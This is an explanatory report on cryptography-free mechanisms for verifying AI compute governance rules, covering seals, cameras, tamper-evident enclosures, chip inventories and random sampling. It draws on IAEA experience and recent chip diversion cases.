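# AI compute governance mechanisms that use no cryptography

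## What is checked, and what cryptography does in the checking

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on the hardware that runs it. "Compute" means processing power. A government may require companies to report their largest computing projects, or two rival states may agree to keep such projects below a limit. In both cases somebody has to check whether the rules are followed, and the party being inspected may have strong reasons to cheat. The operator is the company or state whose chips are inspected, and the verifier is the party that inspects them.

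Many proposals for this checking depend on digital signatures. A chip signs a statement about its activity, and a verifier who never sees the chip relies on the signature to trust the statement. Other mechanisms get their evidence from seals, chip counts, cables, power meters and guarded rooms. They are worth studying because a signature proves nothing once an attacker can forge it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

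### Chips and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI, mostly multiplications and additions. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, does roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. A server holds several chips, racks hold the servers, and fast links connect the racks into a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

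Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results and adjust the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question, without changing the weights.

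The difference between training and inference matters for rule-making because a ban on more powerful models would forbid large training runs but could still allow inference. The two overlap, however, since developers use inference to generate data for training other models. Partly for that reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge the distinction too coarse for checking most of the rules they consider in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

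### Why the rules are rules on chips

Chips are bulky and expensive and use a lot of power, whereas models, data and training methods are files that are easy to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a state can refuse to sell advanced chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead. Tracking either would be much more intrusive, because electricity has many other uses and stored algorithms take up very little space.

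Existing law already works this way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers), and it places extra duties on the model's developer. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach that figure in 29 days. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari points out that such rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has established an independent technical means of checking them.

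### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest account of what a check would have to cover. In their framework, operators declare which large clusters they own and what they did with them, down to the model weights, data and code, through technology that keeps those secrets from leaking. The verifier then has to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as declared. The operator really did train this model, with this code, on this data.
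- The declared work complies with the rules. An operator might honestly report training on forbidden data and hope that nobody notices.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The operator has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have happened, because every large use of chips is known and permitted. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. A much lower threshold would also cover household equipment. By the same authors' figures, 100 high-end gaming GPUs match the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule on tens of AI chips would require monitoring people who buy gaming hardware.

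A sensible cheat will choose the violation that is least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. The regime's overall chance of catching a violation is then about 20 per cent, however good its meters are. An operator could also split a violation between a known building and a hidden one so that neither part crosses the threshold. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold.

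What a verifier must do depends on the rule being enforced. Six goals recur in the literature, and they can be used to assess any mechanism, physical or cryptographic.

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Locate chips | Knowing where AI chips are and who holds them |
| Cap cluster size | Assurance that no group of chips with fast links exceeds an agreed number |
| Rule out large training runs | Assurance that nobody trained a model above an agreed amount of computation |
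| Measure total computation | An estimate of how much work a facility did over a period |
| Identify the model that was run | Proof that outputs came from the declared model and no other |
| Stop forbidden use remotely | A way to halt or slow chips from a distance |

Locating chips helps a verifier find hidden data centres. Measuring total computation helps it find undeclared work in known ones. If declared jobs account for only 60 per cent of the computation, the operator has to explain the rest. Identifying the model lets the verifier check whether a declaration is true. A verifier could in principle enforce a cap on cluster size without learning anything about the models inside, which makes a cap attractive to operators with secrets to protect.

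### What signatures, encryption and hashes contribute

A digital signature is a number that shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose a chip finishes a training job and issues a certificate stating that this model came from this code and this data. If the chip signs the certificate with a key stored inside it, a verifier can check the signature remotely. Such a signed statement is called an attestation. According to Baker and colleagues, these certificates could in principle be enough to check everything on their list except whether hidden data centres exist. This would require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, so that the operator cannot simply suppress an unfavourable certificate. Signatures could also help with hidden data centres.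 A chip might slow itself down unless it regularly receives a licence signed by the verifier, so a hidden cluster without licences would soon be useless.

Encryption keeps information secret from anyone without the key. A verifier may want to put confidential test questions to a confidential model when neither side wants to hand its material to the other. With Confidential Computing, a hardware feature already on the market, each side encrypts its material so that only one agreed program on one particular machine can open it. The program runs the test and releases a short result such as "pass", with a signature that confirms which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

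A hash is a short fingerprint of data. In January an operator gives the verifier the hash of a model's weights, a string of perhaps 64 characters. In June an inspector gets access to the weights file, computes its hash and compares the two strings. If the operator has changed even one weight, they differ. The verifier does not have to store the weights, and neither side needs a key.

Signatures and encryption can fail even when the mathematics is sound, because the key sits inside a device that the operator owns and has unlimited time to attack. An operator who extracts a chip's key can forge that chip's signature on any data. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's protective technologies.

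### Three ways for the mathematics to fail

The mathematics can fail to different depths, and a verifier's remaining options depend on which methods are left standing.

In a *partial failure*, attackers can break today's public-key systems but not their replacements. Two families of public-key systems dominate today, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA, published in 1978, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding the private key, which is the number of times somebody added a known starting point on a curve to itself to reach a known end point.

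A sufficiently large quantum computer would solve both problems, because both reduce to finding the length of a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the cycle has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, and the numbers on either side of 49 each share a factor with 15, which is 3 for 48 and 5 for 50. For a number hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the cycle in a reasonable time. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do it by acting on a combination of a vast number of exponents at once and using interference to reveal the cycle's length. Post-quantum algorithms rest on problems for which nobody knows such a shortcut, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for them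 in 2024.

A website can recover from a partial failure through a software update, but a chip may not be able to. Ansari describes a proposed design in which thousands of small blocks on a chip check licences with elliptic-curve circuits, using public keys held in memory that the factory writes once. Nobody can update such a circuit after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

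In a *public-key failure*, the replacements are broken too, but hashes and shared-secret methods remain secure. Theorists call such a world Minicrypt, a name from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo that appears in a comment on AI's progress in codebreaking that Willison (2026) reproduced in July. Two parties who have met and exchanged a secret key can still encrypt messages and detect changes to them, but strangers can no longer agree on a secret over an open line. One type of signature would still work because it needs only hashes. The signer publishes the hashes of two secret numbers, and later reveals one number to sign "yes" or the other to sign "no". Each pair works only once, so practical versions combine many pairs.

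Shared secrets are a poor substitute for signatures in a treaty. If a chip and a verifier hold the same key, either could have produced the chip's report. A verifier who accuses an operator therefore cannot prove to a third country that the report came from the chip.

In a *total failure*, nobody trusts any cryptography, including hashes. The operator in the earlier example might be able to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the first. To hold the operator to one set of weights, the verifier would need a copy of the weights themselves, kept in a place that both sides guard.

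### The position in December 2026

Public evidence points to a partial failure of cryptography, perhaps one that needs no quantum computer. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said in a joint statement with two other federal offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agency saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but it also told owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

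Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies have nonetheless moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

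The statement does not name an algorithm, give a cost for an attack, or indicate whether anyone has carried one out in full. It also omits the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders have tried to infer the missing details from the NSA's technical guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size but still tolerates RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the guidance reports no leap in quantum hardware. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew a similar conclusion about the curves in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and added that the continued acceptance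 of RSA suggests no progress on factoring.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the same choices would appear in the new document with or without a new attack. That objection weakens the inference from the list but doesn't affect a separate report. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very widely used curve, is broken. To a cryptographer, "broken" can mean only that an attack takes less computation than the designers promised, which may still be more than anyone can carry out. The 256-bit curves are therefore the most likely to have been broken, though this has not been officially confirmed. Confirmation may be slow, since Soghoian also relays a Reuters report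 that the NSA has halted the companies' cryptography research and wants a first look at any later findings.

There is little evidence for anything worse. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's recent published results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But post-quantum schemes are not immune to attacks found with AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used shared-secret cipher. Neither result affects a system in production. A verification scheme meant to last for decades on chips that are hard to update still has to allow for more such results.

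### Mechanisms that need no keys

A mechanism uses no cryptography if its evidence would still hold after somebody published every private key in the world, including secret keys that two parties share. The test covers both mathematical breakthroughs and stolen keys, since either leaves the verifier in the same position. A count of chips in a locked hall passes. A power meter that signs its readings and sends them over the internet fails, even though it measures a physical quantity, and many methods that their designers call physical depend on cryptography in similar ways. A bare hash passes because it has no key, but a mechanism that relies on a hash would not survive a total failure of cryptography.

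Mechanisms also differ in whether they prevent a violation or reveal it. If a manufacturer builds a chip with only slow external connections, its owner cannot make it exchange data quickly, even if no one is monitoring it. A record of electrical power use only gives an inspector grounds for suspicion. Similarly, tamper-proof equipment resists interference, while tamper-evident equipment shows traces of it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for violations and leave the penalties to states.

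Prevention carries a political risk, because anyone who can switch off another country's chips can do so in a trade dispute as well as after a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss requiring several parties to approve any such action. A limit fixed in the hardware at the factory avoids that risk, but nobody can relax it later for an operator with a good reason. Relying on evidence after the fact lets the operator run its machines freely but gives the verifier little time to act. An inspector who reads the power records once a month may learn of a 29-day training run only when the operator already has the finished model.

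## Seals, tamper-evident enclosures and cameras

Inspectors need to know whether anyone has opened a cabinet, removed a chip or rewired a meter between visits. The simplest aid that needs no cryptography is a seal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, is the main source of experience with seals on property that belongs to the party under inspection. The agency reports having more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

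### What a seal does

The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The seal can be as flimsy as a strip of paper. Johnston (2005) explains in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a lock resists or delays entry, while a seal only records that somebody entered. Roger Johnston, who tested seals for many years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also objects to calling any seal "tamper-proof". Nobody can prove such a claim, and a seal that nobody could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering.

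Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Simply cutting the seal off does not count, because the next inspector will see that it is missing. A seal therefore works only if someone later inspects it.

Inspectors must examine the whole sealing system, which the glossary defines as the container, the means of attachment (often a wire) and the seal. An intact seal on a cabinet's front door doesn't show that the cabinet stayed closed if the back panel can be unscrewed.

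### Random marks as identity

An inspector who finds a seal closed still has to check that it is the one originally fitted. A serial number is not enough, because anyone with the right tools can stamp the same number on a copy. Seal designers therefore rely on chance features that even the manufacturer would struggle to reproduce, such as scratches, the arrangement of cut fibres or the positions of particles in plastic. The inspector photographs these features when fitting the seal and later compares the photographs with the seal found in place.

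This kind of identity involves no keys. It would still work if the reference photographs were published, because a forger who knew where each particle lies would have to reproduce that arrangement. However, the verifier has to keep its own copy of the photographs where the operator cannot reach it. Otherwise, the operator could replace the stored photographs with photographs of a counterfeit and would not need to copy the original.

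The IAEA's standard device since the 1960s has been the metal cap seal, a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. Staff give each seal a number and a set of random scratches before sending it into the field. At the facility, an inspector runs a multistranded wire around the item and into the seal's metal base, then snaps the cap on. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the scratches and solder smears inside the cap with the picture taken at installation. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 manual, calls the seal simple and cheap but the visual comparison very labour-intensive.

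The manual describes other passive seals, meaning seals without electronics, that an inspector can read on the spot:

- The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a loop of many plastic optical fibres. The inspector passes the loop around the item and closes both ends inside the seal body, which cuts into the bundle and leaves a random pattern of fibres that still carry light. The inspector then places the seal in a reader, shines a light into the ends and records the pattern. At the next visit a new picture should match the old one, and so should the glints from reflective particles moulded into the body.
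- Ultrasonic sealing bolts hold down the lids of spent-fuel containers under water. Each bolt takes the place of an ordinary one and contains randomly arranged metal discs, together with a part that breaks if anyone tries to remove it. The inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. If the breakable part has gone, the reader detects its absence and can still identify the bolt. These seals can last for decades.
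- Adhesive seals deform visibly when somebody peels them off and sticks them back. The IAEA uses them for 24 hours at most.

The field verifiable passive seal, which Wagman describes in *Small device, big effect*, is replacing the metal cap. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and an inspector can attach it without tools. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader, and on returning takes new ones to compare with them. The result is available immediately, whereas a metal cap has to be sent to Vienna first. The time saved matters because the IAEA verifies so many passive seals, over 17,000 in 2021.

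A seal's materials can also make opening more obvious. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent disc, built at Sandia National Laboratories, full of coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. The arrangement of the beads identifies the seal, and the colour change is irreversible. Of 83 prototypes assembled for testing, one darkened without any interference and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. Within three to four months at room temperature, seals of this design could become dark enough for an inspector to mistake age for tampering. At 55 °C they darkened noticeably within four days, which suggests they would work poorly near hot computer equipment.

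### How seals fare against attackers

The Los Alamos team has defeated every seal it has reported testing. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia (1996) studied 94 seal designs, 91 passive and three electronic. They demonstrated 132 attacks, at least one for each design, using tools one person could carry. On average, an attack cost $56 and took one practised person 4.3 minutes, with times ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes.

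Expensive seals did little better, as each extra dollar in price added only about one second to the time needed to defeat a seal. The correlation between price and defeat time was very weak, at 0.08. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 successful attacks on 198 seals and again found that high-tech seals were no harder to beat than many simple ones. By 2006 the team had examined 244 designs, and the median attack took 43 seconds.

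Johnston, Warner and colleagues reported in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2005) that they had defeated at least 20 types of seal then in use for nuclear applications somewhere in the world. They also pointed out that a treaty inspector has a harder job than an ordinary security guard. A guard works for the building's owner and faces a few intruders, whereas an inspector has to detect cheating by a state that owns the building, can use its national laboratories and is alone with the seals for most of the year. Inspectors may not be allowed to touch the items and may have to watch while the host's staff fit and remove the seals, although few seals were designed to guard against a dishonest installer.

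The defeat times are for an attacker who has already worked out and practised the attack, so they exclude preparation that may take months. A seal counted as defeated if the tampering passed the inspection procedure in use for that seal, and a closer examination might have exposed some of the attacks. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the team does not freely share its methods. Even so, a state that wants to cheat on an AI treaty could do the preparation, and a verifier should assume that such a state can defeat any individual seal.

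### Procedure and layering

Johnston argues that seals can be useful, but that their effectiveness depends critically on the procedures for buying, storing, fitting, inspecting and disposing of them, and on the training of the people involved. In his experience, there is almost always an inexpensive change that makes a given seal much better at revealing tampering. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) adds that no seal is best for every purpose, since the choice depends on the adversary, the staff and the container, among other things. According to a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the defeat of one seal does not mean that the whole security programme has failed.

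White and colleagues recommend replacing seals periodically, because a seal left in place longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack and profit from it. Seal designs should also change from time to time; the metal cap seal had been in use for more than 45 years when they wrote. Johnston prefers a seal that stores a secret when fitted and destroys it when opened, so an intruder has no alarm to hide and does not know what a fresh seal should display. This design would fail the test of still working after all secrets are published, although the secret need not involve public-key cryptography.

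Where nuclear material is hard to reach, and therefore hard to measure again, IAEA inspectors often cover a route with two devices that do not share a weakness, either two different types of seal or a seal and a camera. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a newly approved dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. If a seal and a camera each have a 50 per cent chance of revealing an intrusion, and the two chances are independent, together they have a 75 per cent chance of revealing it.

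Scale also helps the verifier of AI chips, because tampering with many chips means opening many seals undetected. A cluster of 10,000 chips in racks of 72, with one seal per rack, has 139 seals. At 4.3 minutes per seal, one practised person could open them all in about ten hours, so the labour is little deterrent. But if each opening carries an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving a trace that inspectors find, the chance of opening all 139 without being caught is below one in a thousand. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same reasoning to suggest adapting nuclear seals to data centres. They accept that some older seals can be broken, but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

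The calculation assumes that the openings are independent trials. If the operator has perfected a way to open one model of seal without leaving a visible trace, it will work on all 139. Mixing several kinds of seal at random across the hall would restore some of the advantage.

### Sealing a data centre

Nuclear seals are often on containers that nobody has a reason to open, so they stay closed for months or years. A data centre has more kinds of things worth sealing, and its staff have legitimate reasons to open most of them.

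| What to seal | What a secret opening could allow | Ordinary reason to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Rack doors and panels | Removing, adding or swapping chips | Replacing failed chips, fans and power supplies |
| Unused network ports and cable connectors | Adding fast links between groups of chips | Replacing a faulty cable or switch |
| Power meters and their wiring | Making readings too low | Calibration and electrical repairs |
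| Cameras and recorders | Replacing or deleting pictures | Changing storage or batteries |

Meters and cameras are worth sealing because the verifier's conclusions depend on them. The IAEA already seals its own monitoring equipment and enclosures that protect signals from that equipment. Racks are harder to seal because an ordinary rack has perforated doors for airflow, removable side panels and openings for cables. A seal on the door would be of little use until someone closed off those routes.

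Repairs are the bigger problem. If 5 per cent of chips need repair each year, an illustrative figure, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 500 repairs a year, or about ten a week, and each one would break a seal. Repairs would break the seal on a typical rack between three and four times a year. Across 4 million chips there would be 200,000 repairs a year, nearly twelve times the number of passive seals that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. Sending each seal to Vienna would be impractical at this scale, so inspectors would need seals they can check on the spot. Large sites would probably need a resident inspector to witness repairs and fit new seals.

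Smaller compartments would reduce the disruption. At the same failure rate, a sealed box containing one chip has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year without a failure. The chance falls to 66 per cent for a tray of eight chips and 2.5 per cent for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne raise this trade-off for enclosures that nobody may open once they are closed. Among other remedies, they suggest including spare chips and leaving failed ones in place. They expect this to work better where all chips connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, than where chips are linked in a grid, as Google's AI chips are. In a grid, a single failed chip complicates the routing of data.

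### Cameras

A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a rack since the last visit, and a camera can also show when, who did it and what they took. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and then install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Data centres typically have security cameras already, but the verifier would want its own, or at least control over the recordings.

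Under the IAEA manual's rules, cameras must cover the whole area of interest, which usually takes two or more. The interval between pictures must be much shorter than the time needed for the fastest possible removal, so that any moving item appears in at least two pictures and the reviewer can tell which way it went. If a technician needs six minutes to pull out a tray of chips and wheel it to the door, a picture every two minutes would catch the tray at least twice. The hall also needs a backup light so that the cameras can still record usable pictures if the main lights go out.

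According to the manual, cameras work best in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for a removal. A spent-fuel pond fits that description, but in a busy data hall, a technician replacing a failed tray looks much like one illicitly removing a working tray. Reviewers would have to match each event on film with an entry in the repair log. Even then, the footage would not show the circuit boards inside the tray or what the chips were computing. Operators may also object to a foreign government filming the layout of their machines.

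The IAEA's current cameras protect their images with public-key cryptography. A verifier could instead record inside a sealed housing and send an inspector to collect the storage, but nobody would see the images until the inspector had visited.

### Enclosures that sense intrusion

ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report as part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The proposal pairs AI chips with a small processor that checks whether the chips are following agreed rules. An operator could bypass the processor by tampering with the hardware, so both sit inside a secure enclosure, which might surround a single chip, a tray, a rack or even an entire building. The enclosure can provide much of its protection without the digital signatures that the processor's reports depend on.

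The simplest enclosure is only tamper-evident, like a large seal. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for checking past use, as long as inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop a violation immediately. This version probably needs no battery or destructive parts, so it could be ready sooner.

A tamper-responsive enclosure monitors itself continuously. It can measure the capacitance of a conductor wound through its walls or the electrical resistance of a conducting mesh, either of which changes when someone drills or cuts into it. A third method sends radio waves through the interior and detects changes in how they return, although tests of the prototype had used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, rapid temperature changes and manipulation of the supply voltage. A battery keeps the system running when someone unplugs the machine, and several independent sensors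 can each trigger the response, so an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one.

The response depends on what the enclosure is for. To protect secrets, it can erase stored data and keys. To prevent an operator from using the chip outside the agreed rules, it has to disable the chip permanently before the attacker gets through. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do so:

- Capacitors charged during normal operation can release a destructive surge of voltage into the chip. Engineers could add them to existing designs without changing the chip itself.
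- Antifuses, tiny switches that close once and can never open again, can leave the chip's circuits in a state in which they no longer function. The manufacturer has to build thousands or millions of them into the chip.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns quickly and very hot, can destroy critical parts when an electrical pulse ignites it. This is the most experimental of the three.

None of these mechanisms needs a cryptographic key, but a false alarm is expensive with all of them. If each chip had its own enclosure, and one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip by mistake each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips costing $30,000 each would lose $300,000 of hardware a year. That is only 0.1% of what the chips cost, but a fault shared by all the enclosures, such as a sensor that triggers by mistake in a heatwave, could destroy far more at once.

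Cooling is a serious engineering obstacle because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the enclosure is supposed to have no holes. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

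Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest American security rating for such products. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably compromise the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters because an operator who wants to free 10,000 chips has to pay it up to 10,000 times. Nobody has yet shown an enclosure of this quality around a full-sized AI server, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open problems in verification.

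### A broken seal after a routine repair

Suppose an inspector returns to a data centre after 30 days and finds the seal on one rack cut. The operator says a technician replaced a failed power supply overnight.

Under IAEA practice, the inspector would first ask whether the operator had reported the break. The glossary requires notification by the fastest means available when somebody breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency. A prompt report counts in the operator's favour but may not resolve every concern. In 2005 Iran notified the IAEA before removing seals at a uranium conversion site. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the agency's governing board met within days and expressed serious concern, because it was clear who had removed the seals but not what Iran intended.

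The inspector can check the operator's account of the power supply failure against the camera footage and the repair log, and ask to see the failed part. The inspector then counts and identifies the chips in the rack. The IAEA treats a broken seal as an anomaly, not necessarily a sign that material is missing, and resolves it by measuring the nuclear material again. If all the uranium is there, the matter is largely closed.

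A recount is less conclusive for AI chips. All 72 chips may be in the rack today, but they could have been connected to something else for up to 30 days, and no later inspection can measure the computation they did in that time. The inspector can still calculate an upper limit. 72 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40 per cent of peak, could perform about 7.5 × 10²² operations in 30 days, which is less than 1 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier can record the whole amount as unexplained and still rule out a large training run on that rack alone. An operator would need about 134 such racks, all with unexplained gaps, to reach the threshold in the same month.

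The effects of a lasting alteration are harder to bound. Someone who opened the rack for ten minutes could have added a network card or altered a meter, and a new seal would then protect the alteration. So before resealing the rack, the inspector has to examine the inside and compare it with earlier photographs.

An operator could also hide false repairs among real ones. In the cluster with ten repairs a week, one false repair a week would be hard to notice in the totals, but over a year it could give the operator access to 52 racks holding 3,744 chips. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the operator to keep every failed part in a sealed store, where an inspector can test whether it failed.

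## Inspecting data centres and counting chips

For a chip inventory, the operator lists which AI chips it holds and where, and inspectors visit to check the list. They need access to the building and a way to recognise a chip, but no cryptographic keys. Later checks depend on this count. Inspectors who find a broken seal compare their recount with it, and a verifier needs it to estimate how much computation a site could have done.

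### The declaration and the baseline visit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty articles that set out what an operator would declare. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

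Inspectors then make a baseline visit to check the register against the chips in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes such a visit, in which American officials or accredited auditors check whether exported chips are still where they should be. Beforehand, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check the escorts' credentials. They count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample, compare both with the inventory, and photograph what they have verified. Their report lists any discrepancies and becomes the starting point for the next visit.

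Inspectors also need records that the operator did not write, because a false list can be internally consistent. Sales and customs records help, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings total past shipments and do not show what a site holds today. Rough figures can still be useful. If a company bought 5,000 chips and its only declared building has room for 1,000, the inspector knows something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

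Nobody has a complete list of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Owners could declare most of the rest. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and inspections of declared sites will not find them.

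### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing. A random check then finds a chip in its place with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of discovering at least one gap is therefore about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, *f* is 0.01. With 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same for a million declared chips with 10,000 missing, because it depends on the share missing and barely on the size of the site.

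Small diversions are much harder to find. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting missing chips among 100,000 declared ones. It also shows how long the missing chips would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if they were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak.

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁵ operations |
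|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 290 days |
| 100 | about 3,000 | 8 years |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 50 years |

Sampling therefore works best against the diversions that matter most for large training runs. It works badly for enforcing a rule with a low threshold, or for catching an operator who takes 100 chips from each of many sites.

Inspectors have to pick each chip at random from the whole hall. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill 1,389 racks, and an operator could take all 1,000 missing chips from just 14 of them. If inspectors saved time by checking five whole racks, they would examine 360 chips but have only a 5 per cent chance of including one of those 14 racks. Checking 300 individually chosen chips would still give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Assuming ten minutes per chip, this would take 50 hours of work, or less than two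 days for a team of four. The inspectors should also draw the random numbers after they arrive, with dice if necessary, so that the operator cannot fill the selected slots in advance.

### Dummies and moved labels

The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at an empty or false slot notices. A recent American criminal case suggests that inspectors may miss false ones. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment of three people with ties to the server maker Supermicro over servers allegedly diverted to China. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors allege the defendants stocked a warehouse in South-East Asia with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two people loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer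 and putting them on the dummies. The same dummies allegedly fooled U.S. Department of Commerce inspectors in a later audit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

If an inspector recognises a dummy only with probability *d*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent are dummies and the inspector recognises half of those examined, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

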